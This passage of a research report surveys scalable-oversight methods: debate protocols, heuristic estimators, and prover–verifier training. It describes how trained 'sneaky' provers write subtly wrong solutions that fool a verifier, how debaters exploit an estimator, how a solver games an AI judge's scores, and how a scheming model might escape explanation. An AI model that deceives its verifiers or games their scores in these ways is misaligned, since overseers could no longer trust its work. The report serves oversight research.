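| AND, all 99 true | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

The whole tree has 99⁵ final claims, also about 9.5 billion. For the first argument, random sampling catches a false answer at least once in 1,024 runs on average. For an AND argument, the bound is no better than what picking one final claim at random would achieve.

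Claims that something does not exist usually have the AND form, as in Alice's argument that no interval contains a factor. If she instead claims that x is not prime because 7 divides it, her argument depends on one subclaim, so Bob knows exactly what to check, and ρ is 1.

Honesty now wins on each individual question, not just on average. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins every run, whatever Bob does. Bob's prescribed strategy works against every dishonest Alice, so he doesn't have to adapt to her. He also doesn't need to know which subclaims are true, and a program could do his part, which is a calculation and a random draw. The second prover therefore matters much less, and the protocol resembles the spot checks that Chen and colleagues use with a single prover. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition behind those checks as a special case of their own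 condition, in which every answer has the same weight.

### The lower bound for black-box judges

No protocol can do much better if its players can only ask the judge questions. Li and colleagues prove this for arguments with d levels in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final claims are different. A checker who asks m questions can distinguish the true situation from some false one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. To be right 90% of the time, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions, which is 820 for ρ = 4 and five levels.

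The proof constructs an error that the checker will probably miss. A checker that can ask only a few questions must leave most final claims unexamined. If the argument is sensitive, there is a set of final claims that the checker is unlikely to examine and that would change the overall answer if their truth were reversed. An adversary can reverse exactly those claims, and in most runs the checker will see no difference.

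The count includes questions that an honest Bob asks while helping the judge. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same dispute with only one question from the judge, but the debaters must still work through the whole tree. The bound is also for one particular way of splitting the claim, and Alice may be able to find a more stable one.

The lower bound depends on treating the judge as an oracle. Li and colleagues cite IP = PSPACE as evidence that much stronger protocols are possible for anyone who can read the judge's code, though they think this is implausible for human judgment. The bound therefore does not rule out a better protocol for a machine judge whose code is available. With sum-check, for example, Alice could not hide a factor among her intervals, but an honest prover might have to do the entire computation.

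### What a cheap machine judge changes

A guaranteed catch rate of 1 in 1,024 can still be useful with a machine judge, which can run the debate thousands of times. About 4,700 runs raise the chance of catching a false answer to 99%. A person who takes one minute per verdict would need 78 hours to judge them all, while a program that takes a millisecond per verdict would need about five seconds.

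The debaters' work does not shrink in the same way. In each run, Alice has to answer 99 subclaims at each of five levels, which adds up to at most 2.3 million answers over 4,700 runs.

Faster checking also can't compensate for an unstable argument with many levels. A program that checks a million claims per second could check all 9.5 billion final claims of the five-level AND argument in under three hours, if Alice could write them out. With ten levels, it would need nearly three million years.

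Repeated runs also require a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 4,700 runs about 99% of the time. Counting her losses would not show whether she is honest, because a dishonest Alice might lose just as rarely. A learned verifier may make such errors, unlike an exact program.

Exact judges are best at mathematics, but one bad step can ruin a proof, so ρ is high there. Stable arguments are more natural in empirical science or law, where many pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but the final claims in those fields usually need a person or a learned verifier to check them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having Alice supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover–estimator debate for the less exact ones. This would work only if the less exact part of the argument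 is stable.

### Experiments so far

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover–estimator debate. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger language models judged the final claims by majority vote. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, to imitate the theory, which requires the estimator to adapt to the prover. They report that the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

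Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that small scale is not the only cause. The experiment gives limited support for this, because a model with a billion parameters may be unable to split a claim into a sound, stable argument. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the theory it plays a zero-sum game against the prover. Their result suggests that the equilibrium may be hard to reach, but it doesn't contradict the theorem.

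Simpler forms of debate have done better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe Google DeepMind experiments in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a language model judged them. When they trained the solver without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate outperformed consultancy in code, logic and mathematics when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

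Neither result shows that the critics can find a flaw in an argument designed to hide it. In his exchange with Barnes, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wants future studies to test whether judges reach the correct answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case with Buhl, proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook proof and the judge can't. The debaters would argue over whether the textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could present a different, valid proof, so checking the mathematics would not settle the question.

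## Heuristic arguments for claims that have no proof

Suppose a developer claims that a trained network will give a dangerous answer to fewer than one in a billion of its inputs. If the developer formally defines "dangerous" and the distribution of inputs, the claim is mathematical, and a proof checker could accept a proof of it. But the only proof anyone knows how to write may be a list of the network's answers to every possible input. A heuristic estimator would accept a much shorter argument, but would return only an estimate.

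### Why some true claims have no short proof

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues suggest that unprovable truths are common and mostly mundane. Suppose a complicated function f gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern. If f behaves like a series of coin flips, it is almost certainly true that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1. A proof would have to exploit some regularity in f, and there isn't one. On this view, mathematicians prove as much as they do partly because they choose subjects with plenty of structure, such as the prime numbers.

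A trained network has structure that nobody can write down. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for formal explanations of what neural networks do, gives the example of GPT-5.6. The model solves a high share of randomly generated mathematics problems. Although anyone can measure that share by running the model, it can't be derived from the weights by any known method.

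Testing is good enough for measuring common failures, but rare ones require many more tests. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million random tests without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. Tests also cover only the inputs the developer can sample, which may not include the situations that matter most.

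Number theorists can also reach a reasonable belief by estimating how often a pattern should occur. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would be true for about one x in 191. They are slightly related, for example because x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, and correcting for such relationships raises the estimate by about 30%, to one in 145. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but mathematicians strongly expect that there are.

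The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts one pair in 191, but one of the two numbers is always even. Both estimates start from the presumption of independence and change once an argument shows a connection between the numbers.

### What an estimator must do

Unlike a proof checker, which may leave a claim undecided, a heuristic estimator always gives a number. It takes a formally defined quantity X and any number of arguments:

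Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) = the best estimate of X in light of arguments π₁ to πₙ.

With no arguments, a heuristic estimator gives a default guess for a quantity X. For a yes-or-no claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate is a probability. One valid proof settles a question, but any heuristic argument may have missed something, so the estimator has to be able to combine several.

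Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for the same arguments.
3. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever else the estimator has read.
4. An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
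6. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has given a general definition of "irrelevant" or "connects". In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

A simple estimator that returns the midpoint of the best proven lower and upper bounds on X gives inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are complicated quantities, and all anyone can prove is that each is either 0 or 1. The midpoint rule estimates AB at 1/2, although 1/4 is the sensible guess. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

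A heuristic estimator is deliberately not required to get closer to the truth with each valid argument, although that property would be attractive. Suppose X = A + B + C, where each term is either +1 or −1, and the default estimate is 0. A proof that A = +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true value is −1, so a correct proof has made the estimate worse.

### A circuit with a shared input

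The circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND c) shows how an argument changes an estimate, in this case of how often the circuit outputs 1 when its three inputs are fair coin flips.

1. Each AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, so its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. For any two events, the probability of at least one is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of both. If the gates were independent, both would output 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and the estimate would be 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16.
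3. An argument now points out that both gates read a. They both output 1 exactly when a, b and c are all 1, which has probability 1/8, or 2/16. The first estimate subtracted 1/16 too little.
4. The corrected estimate is 7/16 − 1/16 = 6/16, or 3/8.

This is exact. Of the eight possible inputs, the circuit outputs 1 for three: 110, 101 and 111.

The missing 1/16 is the covariance of the two gates, the amount by which the probability that both output 1 exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. The error is much larger for another three-input circuit from Christiano and colleagues, where assuming independence gives 30/64, nearly twice the true value of 16/64.

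A circuit with only eight possible inputs doesn't need an estimator, because every input can be checked. With 300 coin flips there would be about 10⁹⁰ inputs, too many to check, but a program can still go through the circuit gate by gate, and someone who notices a shared wire can still point it out.

### Cumulant propagation

The best general method in the 2022 paper extends this correction to larger groups of variables. Its simplest version, mean propagation, works through a calculation step by step and keeps only an average for each intermediate value. It estimates the average of a product by multiplying the averages of its factors. This fails even for a squared variable. If z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

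Covariance propagation also keeps track of how each pair of values varies together, which fixes that error. But a product of three values can depend on a relationship that no pair reveals. The quantity that captures it is the third cumulant:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

The first cumulant is the average and the second is the covariance. The third cumulant of three variables X, Y and Z is what remains of the average of XYZ after subtracting the part determined by their averages and covariances. Fourth and higher cumulants extend this to larger groups of variables.

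A calculation with a million steps has about 500 billion pairs of values, so tracking every pair takes too much computation. An argument is therefore a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and the estimator assumes that all the others are zero. In the circuit above, the argument would list the covariance of the two AND gates and the variance of a.

Cumulant propagation has every desired property except respect for proofs, and that failure is serious. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and an argument tells the estimator that X and Y have covariance 0.9 and that Y and Z do too. Nobody mentions X and Z, so it assumes their covariance is 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

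1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

A square can't have a negative average, so the estimate needs correcting. One fix is to guess that X and Z are related through Y, with covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. This is better than replacing negative answers with 0, which would discard all the information behind the estimate and could break the rule that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. The fix works for covariances, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient equivalent for higher cumulants.

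### An estimator as the judge of a game

A heuristic estimator could judge a contest between two provers. The following version is an inference from the definition, not a protocol that anyone has published:

1. Alice makes a claim about a formally defined quantity and submits an argument. The program computes an estimate.
2. Bob submits a dependence that Alice's argument left out, and the program recomputes the estimate from both arguments.
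3. They continue until neither has anything to add or they reach a limit.
4. The program accepts Alice's claim if the final estimate supports it.

If Alice claims that the circuit outputs 1 more than 40% of the time, the estimate of 43.75% from the independence assumption supports her claim. But if Bob points out the shared input, the estimate falls to 37.5% and Alice loses.

No one appears to have built such a game. Christiano and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob with opposing reasons to explain why an estimator must read several arguments, and an appendix analyses what happens when two debaters take turns. The estimator in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* is a player that supplies probabilities and is trained to win, unlike the estimator Christiano and colleagues describe.

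One advantage of the game would be that rhetoric could not affect the result, as with a proof checker. Another would be that Bob could sometimes use the knowledge that an error exists without locating it. In the earlier prime-number debate, Bob could prove that x was not prime, but not which of Alice's intervals contained a factor. An estimator with all six properties would have to be consistent with Bob's proof that there is at least one factor. Because estimates add up, its estimates for the separate intervals would have to total at least 1, which would contradict Alice's claim that none of them contains a factor.

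The corresponding weakness is that Bob can only report dependences he knows about. If Alice can choose the calculation, she may be able to use cryptography to hide a dependence from him, and the program will still assume independence.

### How selective arguments mislead

Even when both players can find arguments easily, the estimate may end up far from the truth. Suppose X is the sum of 300 terms, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1, so the true total is 0. The program estimates each unseen term at 0, which is the right average, and each argument reveals one term. Alice wants a high estimate and reveals only the +2s, while Bob wants a low one and reveals only the −1s. After 50 turns each, the estimate is 100 − 50 = 50. After 100 turns each, it is 100, and Alice has no +2s left. Bob needs another 100 turns alone to bring it back to 0, and by then the players have revealed every term.

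Every argument in this debate is correct and Bob plays as well as he can, but he loses because each of Alice's arguments moves the estimate twice as far as his. In the infinite version that Christiano and colleagues analyse, later terms count for less and the true total is finite, but the debaters drive the estimate towards infinity. Even when X provably lies between −1 and 1, as in another of their examples, well-chosen arguments can push the estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

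Picking the terms at random and assuming that the rest are similar could protect the program, but this is ordinary sampling, which needs no provers and defeats the purpose of the estimator. Sampling ignores how the circuit works, so it performs equally well on a deliberately scrambled circuit. It therefore can't explain why the circuit behaves as it does or predict how it would behave on other inputs.

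Another remedy would be for the judge to consider who chose the argument. If Alice searched for the argument that would raise the estimate most, the judge also learns that she found nothing stronger. But an estimator as defined above takes only the arguments as input, with no assumption about where they came from. Christiano and colleagues conclude that its output is a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, but that users need to be careful when the source is untrusted. That warning applies to every oversight game, because the source there is always untrusted.

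Their main reply is that the trouble seems confined to badly behaved quantities, such as long sums in which large positive and negative parts cancel. For the number of prime pairs, they expect that a good argument could withstand any set of misleading ones. They turn this into a test for estimators, which requires that some argument should keep the estimate close to the accepted value whatever else an adversary adds. They had no general criterion for which quantities are well behaved.

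A confident heuristic estimate can still be wrong. The basic heuristic gives probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but none exists. The heuristic fails because it treats possible solutions as independent, when every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. A judge that relied on it and accepted claims with an estimated probability of at least 99.99% would have accepted this false claim.

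### Compact proofs of a network's accuracy

Some claims about a model's performance can be proved rather than estimated. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers they had trained to pick the largest number in a short list. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it could guarantee.

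One can always prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on every list. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model finds the largest number. More faithful understanding gave guarantees closer to the true accuracy, so a prover that understands a network better can give the judge a better proof. Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as small errors that accumulate and have no structure a proof could use.

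Assuming independence would help a heuristic argument estimate the error from parts of a network that nobody understands. Suppose such a part contributes 10,000 errors of 0.01, each positive or negative. A proof has to cover the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 100 in magnitude. If the signs are independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. The heuristic estimate may therefore be accurate where the proof's guarantee is too loose to be useful, but it depends on the signs having no hidden pattern.

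### The no-coincidence conjecture

An honest prover can use such a judge only if there are arguments for the claims it wants to defend. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no coincidence principle", which holds that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. The principle is doubtful in full generality, since many mathematical patterns hold for a long time and then break. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore restricts it to one kind of circuit.

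The circuit is reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs, and its inputs and outputs are each 3n bits long. Surprisingly, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros too. About a thousand would do so on average, and the chance that none would is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

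The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier that accepts every circuit with the surprising property when given the right advice string for that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

In this report's terms, the verifier is fully complete but sound only for typical circuits. This guarantee is much weaker than a proof system's, because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, and a dishonest prover who could choose the circuit would look for one of those. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

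The conjecture remains unproven. ARC first tried a simpler version about counting triangles in random graphs, which turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason. Even if the circuit version is true, it implies only that the advice exists. An honest prover also has to find it, and *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that finding explanations for neural networks is practical at "less than 50-50".

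### Estimating rare outputs

Low-probability estimation is the most direct test of whether an estimator can do something that ordinary testing can't. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) tested methods for estimating how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a particular unlikely token first on inputs drawn from a formally defined distribution. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually produce no examples of the event.

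They compared two alternatives to plain sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects the estimate for having searched. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the probability of the rare event from the distribution's tail. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, also reports that both methods did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, which is awkward for the heuristic approach because importance sampling still depends on finding examples of the failure. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights.

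Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has organised its work around beating random sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* introduces the "matching sampling principle", which holds that one can estimate anything at least as well by analysing the mechanism as by sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how bold this principle is. If it is true, someone given the training history of two chess networks could work out how often one beats the other without having them play.

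The same paper contains the best evidence so far. Wu and colleagues gave random weights to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. They then estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs. They did this by carrying cumulants up to order K (from 1 to 4) from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. To establish the true average, they used about 17 billion samples.

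In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. For wide networks, the squared error shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, so with K = 3 doubling the width cuts the error to an eighth. Wu and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, their method beats sampling by a factor that grows with the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

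These results required correcting for a dependence much like the one created by the shared input a. Two different units in a wide random network are only weakly related, but a unit is strongly related to itself, so terms in which the same unit appears twice need separate treatment. Without this correction and one other, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

The rare-event experiment replaced the last activation with a test of whether a value exceeds 3. The computing budget would have allowed about 5,700 samples, too few to reveal much about events rarer than one in 5,700. The cumulant method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or roughly one in 570,000. It outperformed the alternatives tested down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

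The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since reported similar methods for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three of them, including random logic formulas. ARC has also opened a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random MLPs.

### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are the easiest case for the presumption of independence because their weights are independent, which is no longer true after training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees hold only for random weights. They propose splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder. They expect to need a record of the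 training run to find the structured part.

Memory and computation are a second obstacle. A full table of third-order cumulants for a layer of width 256 has about 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has about 4 billion. At a width of 10,000, the third-order table alone would have a trillion. Wu and colleagues avoid storing some of these tables in full, which saves a factor of roughly the width. However, they count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and they report that a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time in their current code. Their method also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games and formal mathematics but not for the requests people send to a chatbot.

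ARC doesn't expect a person to read the explanations. According to *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because an algorithm would use it to compute the estimate. Gradient descent, the method that trains networks, would also search for the explanations, and nothing in this process would reward an argument for convincing a person.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a planned use of heuristic arguments that is simpler than a game. Developers would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Because no opponent points out what the estimate missed, the estimator itself has to withstand attack. Training can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by finding weights for which the estimator is wrong. Wu and colleagues list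 networks with adversarially chosen weights as an open problem, and suggest that the estimator would need to know how the adversary chose the weights.

Critics doubt that the search would find the right explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* considers a scheming model, one that behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. The scheming may contribute nothing to the model's measured performance, so an explanation of that performance need not cover it. But explaining everything irrelevant to performance would take far too much computation. A researcher who has returned to ARC replied that its answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting. In the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, another critic liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme that first tests its assumptions on real models.

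In *Returning to ARC*, ARC estimates that it has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. It also expects that, if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

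## Training a small model to judge a larger one

Nobody has a heuristic estimator that works on trained networks yet, and exact judges can't evaluate ordinary prose. Judging worked solutions, or code written to an informal brief, therefore requires a trained verifier. Developers hope a small network can learn to check a much larger one, but the larger network may learn to fool the verifier faster than the verifier learns to check its work.

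### A judge trained before the game

The simplest procedure is to train the judge first and then keep its weights fixed throughout the debates. The 2018 debate experiment did this with a digit classifier trained on random pixels. One version of the classifier was trained on six pixels and another on four. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge about any of them. The results therefore approximate perfect play against this judge.

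| Pixels | Judge alone | Honest wins, liar may change its claim | Honest wins, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the lying debater has to name a digit first, the judge only chooses between two digits. In the other version, the judge still chooses among ten, as it does without a debate, so that version is the fairer comparison. In it, debate raises the judge's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and by 15 with six.

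Moving second also helped. In six-pixel games where the liar could change its claim, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. In games where the liar had to commit to a claim, most of the successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The designers attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater couldn't refute an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

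The judge was not trained together with the debaters because joint training requires the true label during the game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has one. Prover–verifier training instead trains both sides on questions with known answers, in the hope that the verifier's checks will also work on questions whose answers are unknown.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

When both networks learn, each adapts to the other, and the pair can settle into useless strategies. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who fixes a strategy first and when the question appears. Their smallest example has one hidden bit. The prover sees the bit and always argues that it is 1. It can send "0" only if the bit is 0, "1" only if the bit is 1, and a blank whatever the bit is. The verifier sees only the message.

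Suppose the prover commits first. If it reports the bit truthfully, the verifier learns to read the reports. When the bit is 0, the verifier then assigns probability 0 to the answer 1, and the prover's loss, −log₂ p(1), is infinite. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is −log₂ ½ = 1 each time. The prover therefore does better by sending a blank.

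If the verifier commits first to accepting only "1", the prover's best reply is to send "1" whenever the bit allows it, and the verifier is always right.

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, this good outcome is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message and the prover has no reason to send useful ones. If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that question, without learning to check anything.

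Training a verifier that commits first means accounting for how the prover will respond to every change in the verifier's weights, which takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues therefore trained the two networks in alternation, as if they moved simultaneously, and tested afterwards whether the networks had reached a good outcome. In the task with the hidden plus sign, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. Anil and colleagues took the near-perfect scores from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and they chose that checkpoint by how well it resisted one of the attacks they report. This training can therefore produce a robust verifier, but any given run may not.

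### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought the method to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Working at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, they trained a prover to write solutions to grade-school word problems and a much smaller verifier to score them. Each problem has one known answer, and a program marks a solution correct if its final number matches. No person labels anything during training, which avoids the difficulties of verifiers trained on human labels, but nothing marks the reasoning either.

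The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover, so that the two never train on the same problem.
2. Sample solutions from the untrained prover, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
3. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
4. Train the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.
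5. Stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
6. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their original weights and return to step 3.

In step 3, the verifier sees a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and its loss is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)),

where V is its score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the correct solution scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. A small extra term keeps the scores centred on zero.

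For step 4, Kirchner and colleagues tried three reward rules. The table shows what a helpful prover would earn under each, using made-up scores from a batch with an average of zero. For a sneaky prover, "correct" and "incorrect" are swapped in the first two rules. The third rule has no helpful or sneaky roles.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Convincingness first | Correctness first | Score only |
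|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect | 0.2 | −0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

They also prove a theorem like the one by Anil and colleagues. When the verifier commits first, the game has a stable outcome exactly when a complete and sound way of checking exists. The theorem assumes that a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. The correctness-first rule satisfies this assumption, but the convincingness-first rule violates it because an incorrect solution that scores 0.2 gets a higher reward than a correct one that scores −0.5.

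Convincingness first, the rule that breaks the assumption, worked better in practice. Under correctness first, the sneaky prover did not need steadily more training to win in later rounds, which suggests the verifier wasn't getting much harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly developed different styles and the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. The roles stayed easy to tell apart under correctness first, but under convincingness first the classifier's accuracy fell from nearly perfect at the end of the first round to close to chance in the last.

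### How small the verifier can be

In the main run, the verifier used a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers from there up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but broke down outside that range. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth, the provers became weak and wrote nonsense. For example, one answered "385 dollars" when asked the age of a man five times as old as his nine-year-old daughter.

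A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that the mix of training data was the cause instead, since they had tuned it for only one verifier size.

To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues froze each verifier and trained new sneaky provers against it, separate from the helpful one, using each of the three reward rules. They counted the training steps each attacker needed to fool the verifier. Attackers needed more steps in later rounds and against larger verifiers. After the first round, no attacker fooled a verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks still worked against a verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. These results cover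 only a few known attacks, and Kirchner and colleagues say the set is far from complete.

The sneaky solutions that still fooled the verifier became harder to spot. In one problem from round 3, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution is tidy and correct until it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 graded sneaky solutions piece by piece, the average piece improved over the rounds, but the worst piece stayed bad in every round.

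*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) builds its game around this kind of local flaw. A generator alters one correct step to make it wrong, and a verifier labels single steps as correct or incorrect. The verifier then has to identify the actual error, whereas it could judge a whole solution from some other clue.

### What human readers could check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover without a verifier, only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

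The main human test covered the helpful prover. Seventy-five contractors gave 15,983 judgments under the same time limit, without a calculator or scratch paper. The analysis excludes four people who did no better than chance, and problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster over successive rounds. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as the untrained model's, though the helpful prover solved many more problems. The training therefore preserved the model's original legibility but did not improve it.

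By contrast, people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately as training went on. The evidence for this decline is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or tiredness may have affected the later rounds. Tiredness could explain the decline, but practice can't, since it should have made people better at catching wrong solutions in the later rounds.

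In the same pilot, people's accuracy on solutions from provers trained with the score-only rule didn't change significantly over three rounds. This weakly suggests that the separate roles matter for legibility to people as well as for the verifier's robustness.

No human verdicts were used in training, so the solutions became easier or harder for people to check as a side effect of a game against a small model. This matters for whether a machine judge removes the pressure to persuade people. Two years later, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites this experiment for the finding that prover–verifier training helps human raters under time pressure. The experiment covered only one set of easy problems with standard solutions.

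### The cost of legibility

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers.

Accuracy may fall partly because the prover has to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to write up the result. Kim and Lee implemented this by first training a solver for correctness and freezing it. A translator then rewrote each of the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier could check, and had to keep the solver's answer even when it was wrong. A sneaky translator, given the true answer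 so that it could avoid it, wrote convincing solutions with incorrect answers.

The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
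| Single prover trained for both | 22.3% |

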